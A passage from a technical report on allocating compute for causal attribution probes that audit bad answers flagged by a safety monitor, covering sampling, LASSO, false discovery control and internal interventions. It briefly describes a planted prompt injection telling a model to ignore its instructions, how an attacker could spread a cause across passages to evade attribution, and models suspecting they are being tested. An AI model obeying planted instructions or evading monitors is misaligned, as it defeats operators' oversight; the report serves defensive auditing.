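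Running causal probes on all the flagged answers is wasteful when most of them are good. Suppose a language model first reads all 10,000 and keeps 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. This leaves 568 answers, 72 of them bad. Reading an answer takes roughly as much compute as one scoring pass, so the operator uses about 10,000 passes on reading and 22,720 on auditing the remaining answers. With about a third of the budget, the operator finds the causes of 72 bad answers instead of 20.

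### Why some audits have to be random

The screen still misses 20 bad answers a day among the 9.99 million it doesn't flag. By the formula above, the operator would need to audit about 1.5 million random unflagged answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missed answers. At 2,500 audits a day, this would take 600 days.

The bad answers that the screen misses are probably of a different kind from those it catches, so an operator who audits only flagged answers will probably misjudge the problem. Suppose that poisoned pages cause 60 of 100 bad answers and misread documents cause the other 40. If the screen catches 57 of the poisoned cases and 23 of the misreadings, poisoned pages appear to cause 71% of the failures instead of 60%. The error grows if the operator retrains the screen on the audited answers, since these contain too few examples of what it misses.

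*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this bias as long as every answer has some chance of an audit. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability with which the operator selected answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it is good. The estimated number of bad answers is

$$\hat B=\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An audited answer that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, because on average four similar ones were not selected. The estimate is unbiased because answer $i$ contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is $y_i$ and the expected total is the true number of bad answers. Answers with $\pi_i = 0$ can never contribute, and no weighting can correct for their absence.

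Suppose the operator audits 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged answers and 500 of the unflagged ones each day. The flagged audits find about 16 bad answers a day, each with a weight of 5, which gives the correct total of 80 for that group. Each unflagged audit has a weight of 19,980, and these audits find a bad answer about once in a thousand days. The estimate is therefore around 80 on nearly every day, but occasionally jumps above 20,000. Over many days it averages 100, the correct overall total, but a single day's estimate has a standard deviation of about 630, and a year's average still has one of 33.

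With so few audits, the random share is a poor way to count the last 20 bad answers, but it is much better at revealing a large failure that the screen misses entirely. If a new attack makes 0.1% of all answers bad, or 10,000 a day, and the screen flags none of them, 500 random audits a day have a 95% chance of finding at least one within six days. An operator who audits only flagged answers would not find any.

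Keeping some audits random also limits the damage from a bad ranking. If a fifth of the audits are random, finding a failure that the screen misses takes at most five times as long as it would with only random audits, but the operator gives up at most a fifth of the audits that could have gone to flagged answers.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measures this trade-off for a different kind of audit, in which a customer pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that it carried out the agreed training. The company records every training step, and the customer repeats some of them. Steps with unusual changes in the loss or unusually large or small updates rank highest. About 80% of the checks go to the top 15% of steps, and the rest go to steps drawn at random from those that remain. The customer makes the draw only after the company has sealed its records, so the company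 cannot adapt them to the selection.

Xia and colleagues tampered with some steps in 100-step runs and calculated how many checks give a 90% chance of selecting at least one tampered step.

| Tampered steps | Among the top 15% | Random checks | Targeted checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a wrong learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with a wrong learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
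| 5 with a skipped update | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Targeting saves a lot of time when the ranking places even a few of the tampered steps near the top. The skipped updates looked ordinary, so the customer checked all 15 top steps without finding any and then needed 31 random checks. The loss was small only because the top group had just 15 steps. The operator has 10,000 flagged answers, and auditing them could take days without reaching a failure that the screen misses.

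Xia and colleagues calculated these budgets knowing which steps had been tampered with, which a real auditor wouldn't know. An operator can instead set the random share according to how quickly they want to notice a new failure. If a failure affects 0.1% of answers, detecting it within a day takes 3,000 random audits, which would exceed the whole budget at 40 passes each. However, these audits only need to establish whether an answer is bad, so a language model could read each answer once instead. That would use 3% of the budget and, at the 5% error rate assumed above, leave about 150 false alarms a day for people to check.

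## How should the budget be divided between more outputs and more interventions per output?

The more passes the operator uses on one answer, the fewer remain for the others. If they want to estimate an average over the traffic, it is best to cover many answers with a few interventions each. If they want to explain particular bad answers, they need enough passes on each one to find its causes, even if other answers then go unexplained.

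### Estimating an average over the traffic

Suppose the operator wants to know how strongly a retrieved passage typically affects an answer. They draw $N$ answers at random, delete $R$ random passages from each, one at a time, and average all the drops in log-probability. The result is uncertain because some answers depend on their passages more than others do, and because some passages within an answer matter more than others. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between answers and $\sigma_w$ the one within an answer, the variance of the average is

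$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1N\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right).$$

More interventions per answer reduce only the second term, while more answers reduce both. But each new answer may have a fixed cost of $c_p$ passes before the first intervention, in addition to $c_g$ for each intervention. A budget of $B$ passes then covers $N=B/(c_p+Rc_g)$ answers, and substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1B\left(c_p\sigma_b^2+c_g\sigma_w^2+R\,c_g\sigma_b^2+\frac{c_p\sigma_w^2}{R}\right).$$

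Only the last two terms depend on $R$. One grows with $R$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$R^*=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this two-stage rule for benchmarks on which a model attempts each problem several times. Applying it to causal probes is an inference, but nothing in the derivation is specific to benchmarks.

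Suppose each output needs 20 passes before any intervention, because a language model has to read the answer and label it in several ways, and suppose $\sigma_w$ is twice $\sigma_b$. The best number of interventions per output is then $2\sqrt{20}\approx 8.9$, which rounds to nine.

| Interventions per answer | Answers covered per day | Variance, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,761 | 2.5 times |
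| 9 | 3,448 | 1 |
| 18 | 2,631 | 1.1 times |
| 36 | 1,785 | 1.5 times |

A rough estimate of the ratio is enough, because using half or twice the best number of interventions per answer raises the variance by only about 11%. The fixed compute per answer matters more. If it is a single pass to score the full context, the rule gives two interventions per answer. If there is no fixed compute, one is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) similarly shows that one response per prompt is best when choosing between more prompts and more responses per prompt.

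A pilot with two or three interventions per answer is enough to roughly estimate both standard deviations. It is worth running because their ratio can be far from the 2 assumed here. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems and found that the variance within problems was typically only about 0.3 times the variance between them. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, whereas unlimited interventions could narrow the operator's interval by up to 55% if the ratio is 2.

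The operator also must not treat the nine measurements from one answer as independent, because that would make the confidence interval in this example about 1.6 times too narrow.

For a fixed set of answers, the ideal number of interventions on each answer is proportional to its own $\sigma_w$, so answers whose passages differ more in their effects get more interventions. This rule is known as Neyman allocation. But the operator has to estimate each $\sigma_w$, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that estimates from a small pilot can make the rule less efficient than equal numbers. For example, if deleting each of two passages in the pilot has no effect, the answer's estimated $\sigma_w$ is low and it gets few further interventions, even if it depends entirely on one of the other 198 passages.

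### Explaining individual answers

Nine interventions are too few to explain a single answer, since Wainwright's formula gives 13 for one cause among 200 passages and 36 for three causes. If each intervention keeps or removes each passage by coin toss, an average of about four harmless passages will match a given cause in at least eight of the nine interventions, so the LASSO can hardly distinguish them from the cause. With 36 interventions, the expected number that match the cause at the same rate, in at least 32, is about 0.0002.

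It is better to explain fewer answers well than to spread the passes too thinly. If the operator gives every answer the same number of passes and that number is below the threshold, nearly all the explanations become unreliable. Suppose 40 passes find the right causes for 90% of answers, and 20 passes for 20% (both figures are invented). The budget then produces 2,250 correct explanations at 40 passes per answer, but only 1,000 at 20 passes, mixed with 4,000 wrong ones.

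The table shows what the main methods cost for an answer with 200 passages.

| Method | Passes per answer | Answers covered per day | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary splitting | 29 | 3,448 | Removing any one cause changes the answer, and removing harmless passages never does |
| LASSO, with four passes for checks | 40 | 2,500 | A few passages matter and their effects roughly add up |
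| Leave-one-out | 201 | 497 | No cause has a duplicate that can replace it |
| TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues | about 1,170 | 85 | Groups that contain a cause score higher than groups that don't |
| ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues | 3,058 | 32 | A few combinations matter, and so do the smaller combinations inside them |
| SPEX, by Kang and colleagues | 31,488 | 3 | A few combinations matter, and they are small |

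### A staged plan

No method in the table suits every answer, but the operator can start with the LASSO and move an answer to a method that uses more compute only if the LASSO explains it badly. The operator can test this with the four checks, scoring the answer with the full context, with no context, without the passages the LASSO selected, and with only those passages.

If the answer is nearly as probable without the context as with it, the passages as a whole did little to produce it, and a more extensive search through them is unlikely to help. If the answer becomes improbable without the named passages and stays probable with only those passages, they explain it. In all other cases, the monitor runs ProxySPEX, first with the 20 source documents as units and then, if necessary, with all 200 passages.

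The table applies this plan to the 10,000 flagged answers in the running example and to the random sample of unflagged ones. We assume that 30% of the answers move on after the LASSO and that the document search explains half of those. Before the last stage, a person confirms that each answer is bad.

| Stage | Answers | Passes per answer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads random unflagged answers | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
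| A language model reads the flagged answers | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| LASSO and checks | 568 | 40 | 22,720 |
| ProxySPEX on documents | 170 | 173 | 29,410 |
| ProxySPEX on passages, for confirmed bad answers | 11 | 3,058 | 33,638 |
| Total | | | 98,768 |

This just fits the daily budget of 100,000 passes. Running ProxySPEX with all 200 passages on each of the 568 answers would use more than 17 days' budget. If half the answers moved on after the LASSO instead of 30%, the document search would take 49,132 passes, leaving enough for only four answers in the last stage.

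Nobody has tested this plan on causal probes. The closest evidence comes from Pona and colleagues' study of safety classifiers, in which consulting a second model helped only when it was likely to correct the first. They call the share of inputs on which the second model does better the *effective delegation capacity*. Accuracy could fall when a system had to defer to the second model on a larger share of inputs than that. An operator can record how often each stage explains answers that the previous stage could not, and stop sending it the types of answer for which this is rare.

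### False causes across many audits

An operator who audits 2,500 answers a day, with 200 passages each, is in effect running 500,000 tests, one per passage. Even if each test has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless passage as a cause, the operator will get about 500 false positives a day.

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) treat explanation as this kind of testing problem. They replace a feature of the input with an uninformative alternative and test whether the prediction changes significantly. Their method with a proven guarantee was not yet feasible for large applications, so they used an approximate version on real data.

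Coin-toss masks allow a simpler test that takes no further passes. If a passage has no effect, its coin tosses are unrelated to the measured values. The operator can therefore toss that passage's coins again many times on paper and count how often the new tosses correlate with the values at least as strongly as the real ones did. That share is the *p-value*. The test remains valid when passages interact, because it doesn't rely on a surrogate. (Strictly speaking, almost every passage has some tiny effect, but 36 masks will rarely detect it.)

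One way to deal with so many tests is to demand a p-value below $0.05/500{,}000$, or one in ten million, which keeps the chance of even one false cause below 5%. It is usually more practical to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false causes among all the causes named. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last position $j$ at which

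$$p_{(j)}\le\frac{j\,\alpha}{k}.$$

The procedure then names the first $j$ passages, where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate. Suppose each of the 2,500 answers has three true causes and the tests find all 7,500. With $\alpha=5\%$, the procedure names about 7,900 passages, of which about 390 are false, and the p-value threshold is about 0.0008. By a normal approximation, a passage responsible for a third of the variation typically reaches this threshold with about 34 masks, compared with about 85 for the stricter rule.

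The 5% applies to the list as a whole, not to each part of it. If the model wrote some of the answers from memory, no passage caused them, so every passage named as a cause of those answers is a false positive.

The guarantee also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent, and otherwise weakens by a factor of about $\ln k$ for $k$ tests (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021, *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*). For 500,000 tests the exact factor is 13.7, so guaranteeing 5% would require setting $\alpha$ to 0.36%. Dependence matters here because all the p-values for one answer come from the same measurements.

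*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also applies false discovery control to a model's internals, using features of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. It compares each feature with a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that has no link of its own to the outcome, and selects the feature only if its association with the outcome is clearly stronger than the copy's. The method uses recorded activations, so it can show that a feature is associated with the outcome but not that changing the feature would affect the outcome.

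### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Ordinary p-values are valid only if the operator decides in advance when to stop, but *e-values* remain valid whenever the operator stops. E-values are easiest to understand as winnings from a bet.

In each pass, a coin flip determines whether passage 137 stays, and the operator uses the score to guess the result. If the passage has no effect, the score contains no information about the flip, and the guess is right half the time. The operator starts with one unit of money and bets half of their current total each round, so a right guess multiplies the total by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If the passage has no effect, the expected total is one unit at any stopping time, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Eight right guesses in a row give 25.6 units, which is enough to reject the assumption that the passage has no effect.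 The operator can use the same set of masks to bet separately on every passage.

For many tests at once, Xu and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in which every named passage must have an e-value of at least

$$\frac{k}{\alpha\times\text{number of passages named}}.$$

With 7,500 named passages, that is 1,333, or 18 correct guesses in a row. The false discovery rate then stays below $\alpha$ regardless of how the e-values depend on one another, how the operator chose the interventions, or how the operator decided when to stop. In simulations unrelated to language models, this approach needed fewer samples than an earlier method based on p-values. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses similar betting tests to rank the concepts that mattered for a single prediction while controlling the false discovery rate.

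### Moving samples to uncertain cases

Sometimes the operator wants a count rather than an average or a list of causes. For example, they may have removed the passages suspected of causing 72 bad answers and want to know in how many of those cases the model now avoids the mistake at least 90% of the time. This requires generating new answers, which vary from run to run, instead of scoring the old ones.

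Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, developed a method for counts of this kind. Each prompt $m$ has an unknown probability $\theta_m$ of a good result. The method starts from a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which describes the belief about $\theta_m$ before any data. After $r$ good results in $t$ attempts, the belief becomes

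$$\theta_m\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a+r,\;b+t-r).$$

If $\gamma_m$ is the probability that $\theta_m$ lies below the required level, prompt $m$ adds $\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$ to the variance of the count. This term is largest when $\gamma_m$ is ½ and close to zero when $\gamma_m$ is near 0 or 1. The method always samples the prompt for which one more result should reduce this term most.

Sampling some prompts more than others took 43% to 44% fewer generations than giving every prompt the same number on two benchmarks for AI agents. On a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved no generations when the required refusal rate was 95%, because the model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time and no prompt stood out as more worth sampling. It saved between 54% and 84% when the required rate was 80% or lower.

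With few samples, the result depends heavily on the initial belief. At an average of half a generation per prompt, the method had tried 14% to 50% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, so the initial belief alone determined the estimate for the rest. The method needed two generations per prompt to reach every prompt on three benchmarks, and four per prompt on the harmful requests.

Kher and colleagues then compared five initial beliefs. At two generations per prompt on a benchmark of 27 web-search questions, the choice of initial belief changed the adaptive method's average error by up to 4.2, compared with 5.0 when every question got the same number of generations. On 15 household tasks, the adaptive method was more sensitive to this choice (3.4 against 2.7). On the 100 harmful requests, the choice changed the error by about 70 prompts, and five generations per prompt did not reduce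 this difference. A required rate of 95% is hard to establish with so little data. If all rates are equally likely at first, five refusals out of five leave only a 26% chance that the true rate is above 95%, and it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that it is.

Adaptive sampling can also make a wrong statistical model more misleading. In an extension to ratings from 1 to 5, one judge's scores clustered at both ends of the scale, a pattern that one of the statistical models could not represent. The method sampled items with this pattern most, and intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so in only 13% to 23% of runs.

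### Analysing outputs that share causes

The operator can sometimes find the causes of several outputs with fewer masks by analysing them together, provided the outputs share the same units and masks. The sentences of one answer meet this condition, since each pass gives a probability for every sentence. Answers to different questions about the same uploaded file also meet it.

Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2011), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, study a version of the LASSO for this situation. For $J$ outputs, it replaces the usual penalty with

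$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{w_{i1}^2+\dots+w_{iJ}^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of passage $i$ for output $j$. Once a passage has a nonzero weight for one output, giving it a weight for another adds less to the penalty than bringing in a new passage would. The method therefore favours passages that matter to several outputs. For independent, normally distributed measurements, the number of passes it needs is about

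$$2\psi\ln(n-k),$$

where $k$ counts the passages that matter to at least one output and $\psi$ lies between $k/J$ and $k$. For a single output, $\psi=k$, and three causes among 200 passages take about 32 passes. (Wainwright's figure of 36 includes some smaller terms.)

How much the operator saves depends on how differently the causes affect the outputs. Suppose two sentences of an answer depend on the same three passages. If the weights are the same for both sentences, $\psi$ is 3 and joint analysis saves nothing, because the second sentence repeats the information from the first. If one passage matters three times as much for the first sentence, one matters equally for both, and one matters three times as much for the second, $\psi$ is 2.6 and the number of passes falls from 32 to 28. The number can fall as far as 16, but only if some passages make one sentence more probable and the other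 less probable. Passages mostly support the answer in some cases, and there the saving is likely to be small.

Joint analysis never needs more passes than separate analyses when the masks are uncorrelated, but Obozinski and colleagues show that it can need more when the masks are correlated. An operator who often removes neighbouring passages together should therefore compare the two approaches before choosing one.

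Answers with different contexts can't share masks, but they may share a suspected page. If the operator tosses a separate coin for that page in each answer, they can multiply the page's e-values across answers. A page with an e-value of 1.2 in each of 40 answers has a combined e-value of about 1,470, which is strong evidence that it affected at least one of them. To find out which ones, the operator still has to test the answers one by one.

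## Where does the assumption of few causes fail in safety monitoring?

Joint analysis, like nearly every method before it, works best when only a few passages caused each answer. If many passages caused an answer, or none did, the LASSO can still return a short list that looks as convincing as a correct one.

### Three exact cases

Let $f$ be 1 if the answer appears and 0 if it doesn't, and let each mask keep each passage with probability one half. The average effect of a passage is the average of $f$ over the masks that keep it, minus the average over the masks that remove it. This is also the passage's weight in the best linear surrogate, so the LASSO estimates it.

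Suppose any one of $r$ passages is enough to produce the answer. Each passage changes the result only when the mask removes the other $r-1$, which happens with probability $2^{-(r-1)}$. The average effect of each passage is therefore 1/2 when there are two and 1/16 when there are five. Leave-one-out gives every passage a score of zero, because the others still produce the answer.

If the answer needs all of $d$ passages, each one changes the result only when the mask keeps the other $d-1$. Each passage's average effect is therefore $2^{-(d-1)}$, which shrinks just as fast, but here leave-one-out measures an effect of 1 for each.

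In the last case, the answer appears when the mask keeps an odd number of three passages, one of which is passage 1. Adding passage 1 makes the answer appear if the mask keeps none or both of the other two, and disappear if it keeps exactly one. Both situations are equally likely, so the average effect of passage 1 is exactly zero.

| The answer appears if the mask keeps | Average effect | Effect of removal from the full context | Effect of adding to an empty context | Variation that separate weights capture |
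|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of $r$ passages | $2^{-(r-1)}$ | 0 | 1 | $r/(2^r-1)$ |
| All of $d$ passages | $2^{-(d-1)}$ | 1 | 0 | $d/(2^d-1)$ |
| An odd number of three passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With five copies, there is a 32% chance that none of 36 masks removes all of them, in which case every result is the same and the LASSO finds nothing. There is a 37% chance that exactly one mask does. That mask also removes about half of the other 195 passages, which then appear nearly as responsible for the drop as the five copies. The LASSO can fit this single drop with whichever of the removed passages most other masks happened to keep, so its list may be short and almost entirely wrong.

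The odd-number case, or parity, breaks the hierarchy assumption behind ProxySPEX because the only nonzero coefficient besides $F(\emptyset)$ belongs to the set of all three passages, and not to any smaller set inside it. Splitting on any single passage doesn't improve the prediction, so the trees that Butler and colleagues use could find the right passages only by luck. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, can decode a set of three without first detecting its subsets, but takes 31,488 passes. Leave-one-out finds all three passages in 201 passes, but its scores could lead a reader to expect a larger effect from removing two of them than from removing one. Removing two would actually bring the answer back.

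### Which real answers resemble these cases?

Duplicate causes are the most familiar case, and they can hide an attack. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model is asked when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in the context states the date, and another tells the model to ignore its instructions and output the same date. Deleting either text alone changes little because the other still supplies the date, so the malicious text gets almost no leave-one-out score. The answer is right, but an operator would still want to know about the planted instruction.

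Some answers depend on several passages at once, such as answers to the multi-step questions discussed earlier. An agent's harmful action can too, for example if one document contains a payment request and another contains the account number.

Parity is harder to find in ordinary text. Something close to it occurs when a text contains a note that "yes" means "no" in the table below and a second note that reverses the first. Deleting either note flips the model's reading of the table, and deleting both restores it. Butler and colleagues' evidence for the hierarchy assumption, though limited, suggests such cases are uncommon.

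Real answers can also mix these structures. Suppose an answer needs two facts, and each fact appears in two passages. Removing any one passage changes nothing, and neither does adding any one to an empty context, so both single-passage tests fail. But a passage matters whenever a coin-toss mask removes its duplicate and keeps at least one passage with the other fact. This happens with probability ½ × ¾, so the average effect is 3/8, which is large enough for coin-toss masks to find.

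### Causes spread over the whole context

Some answers have no main cause. Suppose each of 200 messages in a long conversation makes the tone slightly more hostile and raises the log-probability of an abusive reply by 0.1, so that removing all of them would lower it by 20. Leave-one-out would show that no single message is the main cause, since all 200 would have the same score.

Any three of the 200 messages account for only 1.5% of the variation over coin-toss masks, but a LASSO fitted to 36 masks could make a few messages look much more important. With so many candidates and so few masks, some messages will match the results by chance. By a rough calculation, the best-matching message typically appears to explain about 23% of the variation in results across those 36 masks, and the best three together more than half. An operator who looked only at those masks would blame three messages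 that are no more responsible than the rest.

Effects also seem to shrink as contexts grow. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out to measure how much models rely on retrieved documents. They estimate an elasticity of −0.68, which means doubling the number of documents lowers the measured attribution by about 38%. If the surrogate's misfit stays the same, detecting an effect 38% smaller takes about 2.6 times as many masks.

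### Causes that are not on the list

A causal probe can only identify a unit that the investigator has listed. The answer may instead come from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the wording of the question, or the model's training. The system prompt is easy to include, since adding 20 sentences of it to the 200 passages raises Wainwright's figure for three causes only from 36 to 37 passes.

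A disposition acquired in training is harder to detect because it is present under every mask. Scoring the answer without the context can reveal it, but not if the disposition needs a trigger. Suppose a model has learned to praise one company's products whenever they come up. The probe identifies the passage that mentions a product, which is correct because the praise disappears without it. The operator deletes the passage, but the model praises the products again when another passage mentions them. If an earlier version of the model is available, scoring the same answer with it takes one more pass and may show that the tendency is new.

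Deletion also cannot reveal an instruction that the model ignored. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, analysed failures on four ordinary benchmarks and found that models most often failed by giving too little weight to relevant text. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and a small Qwen model wrote a comma anyway. Deleting the instruction would probably have changed little, because the model was hardly using it. The operator would have to strengthen or repeat the instruction to see its importance.

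### Are the model's internals sparse?

Inside the model, whether the assumption of few causes holds depends on the choice of unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked the neurons with a gradient method and set all but the top ones to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved the preference for the right verb form almost perfectly. Setting only those 200 to their average activations removed it almost completely.

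When Arora and colleagues used the outputs of the same layers as units, they needed about 100 times as many. The connections were less sparse too. They needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to preserve 80% of the preference.

They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high scores, they selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state.

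This is good evidence that some behaviours have compact internal causes. However, random masks still need many passes to find 200 causes. Wainwright's formula gives 5,415 passes for 200 causes among 459,000 neurons, which would allow 18 audits a day. The gradient method, by contrast, needs only one backward pass per prompt. Subject-verb agreement is also a task the model performs constantly, in sentences where one noun determines the verb's form. It is not known whether a tendency to deceive users is equally compact.

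Other variables sit in dense subspaces, sets of directions that each mix many neurons. Swapping that part of the activations between two prompts changes the answer. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* tests whether swapping a few features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, has the same effect. On Gemma and Qwen models, two geometric measurements predicted the outcome well, with an $R^2$ of 0.89, while model size predicted it worse than always guessing the average. In some of the tests, the same number of randomly chosen features worked as well as the selected ones, so reproducing much of the effect does not prove that the selection found anything meaningful.

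Sparse autoencoders also assume a level of sparsity in the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features. A standard autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. For a real language model, nobody knows the right number. Even a well-trained autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a general one. A feature for threats might not activate on blackmail because a separate blackmail feature does, so an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

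### Components that replace one another

The three exact cases have counterparts inside the model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a component an AND gate if it needs all of its inputs, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER if their effects add up. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

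Suppose two attention heads feed an OR gate. If a search removes components one by one, starting with head A, the output doesn't change, so the search leaves A out. Head B is now the only input, so removing it does change the output, and the search keeps it. If the search starts with B, it keeps A instead. Each result reproduces the model's behaviour but includes only half of the mechanism. If an operator then switched off only the head that the search had kept, the behaviour would continue. A gradient can miss both heads, because a small change to either makes no difference while both are active.

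Some components may compensate only after others are removed. Ablation alone cannot distinguish such a backup from a duplicate that was active all along, because removing the first component has no effect in either case.

Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions. One search starts from the original prompt and replaces activations with those from an altered prompt, which finds complete AND and ADDER gates. The other starts from the altered prompt and restores the original activations, which finds complete OR and ADDER gates. Connections found only by the first search belong to AND gates, those found only by the second belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. If the thresholds of the two searches don't match, some ADDER gates are misclassified.

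The equivalent for passages is to remove each one from the full context and add each one to an empty context, which takes 402 passes for 200 passages. This distinguishes duplicates from passages that only have an effect together. But it would misclassify the parity example as an ADDER, and it would miss the answer that depends on two facts, each with two copies.

### Does the intervention do what it should?

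Removing text creates an artificial input, and Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a model may process it differently from the original. The model's response may therefore be weak evidence of how it reached the original answer. They use a softer intervention that randomly blanks out the model's internal representation of individual tokens, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores.

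This needs a correction because an attribution method that gives higher scores overall keeps more tokens, which alone can make it look better. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the input. With this control, no method was consistently best when they kept the important tokens, although their own method did well when they removed those tokens. An operator faces a similar problem when comparing the removal of three long passages with the removal of three short ones, and should compare sets of similar total length.

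Interventions on a property inside the model can do too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property (its completeness, $C$) and how little it disturbs other properties (its selectivity, $S$). They combine the two in a reliability score:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

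Every method they tested traded one for the other. A completeness of 0.9 with a selectivity of 0.5 gives a reliability of only 0.64.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a model refused a request because it represented the user as a child. An incomplete edit may leave enough of that representation for the refusal to continue, and the operator would wrongly rule out that cause. An unselective edit may also damage the model's representation of the request, so that the refusal disappears for that reason instead. Canby and colleagues found that the more complete and reliable methods had larger effects on the models' behaviour. A weak intervention's lack of effect is therefore poor evidence that the property doesn't matter.

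*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared edits with the activations that occur on similar prompts. In the median case, nearly all of the edit lay in directions where those activations did not vary. Each comparison used at most eleven prompts, so a larger sample would cover more directions. Still, recorded activations cannot show how the model responds in directions where they do not vary.

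In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example because it shows the contrast. But across all single-feature removals that had an effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from recorded activations.

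An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit along a direction with two parts. One part correlates with a concept but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit transfers the signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer by a route the model does not otherwise use.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. An altered input may therefore change the behaviour that the operator wants to study.

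### Planted causes and natural failures

Researchers often test attribution methods by planting a cause, as in most of Wang and colleagues' tests of TracLLM, so that they know the right answer. But a planted instruction usually has a strong effect, sits in one or a few passages, and has little to do with the text around it. Those are the conditions that suit sparse methods best.

Liu and colleagues tested how well different scores separate passages that contain an answer from passages that don't, and found that the surrounding text can matter a great deal. When the other passages came from unrelated questions, text similarity was almost perfect, with an AUROC close to 1. When they were about the same question but did not contain an answer, text similarity fell to chance, while the AUROC of leave-one-out fell by only about 0.01. This supports causal probes, but it also suggests that text similarity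 can be an unreliable way to choose which passages to probe.

Tan and colleagues studied 926 naturally occurring failures. For each one, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They found a clear pair in only 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark, or about 196 in total. In these cases, masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to reverse the model's preference.

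That result supports sparsity, but the analysis included only failures that a single token would correct, which favours sparsity and excludes failures that build up gradually. Even among the selected cases, Tan and colleagues could not explain many errors in mathematics after also tracing the model's internal states. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit while computing a power. They suggest that explaining such an error may require tracing individual neurons.

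Average fit can hide the cases that matter for safety. If the surrogates had an $R^2$ of 0.9 on every good answer in the running example and 0 on all 100 bad ones, the day's average would still be 0.89999.

The same can happen within a single answer. Suppose the log-probability varies between masks with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary reasons, and ten passages raise it by another 7, but only when all ten are present. A mask that keeps each passage with probability 1/2 keeps all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so a surrogate that ignores their joint effect can still reach an $R^2$ of about 0.95. But the full context contains all ten, so the surrogate is wrong by 7 on the only input the model received. Someone who knows how the monitoring works could also deliberately spread a cause across many passages so that no single one stands out.

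### Checks and their costs

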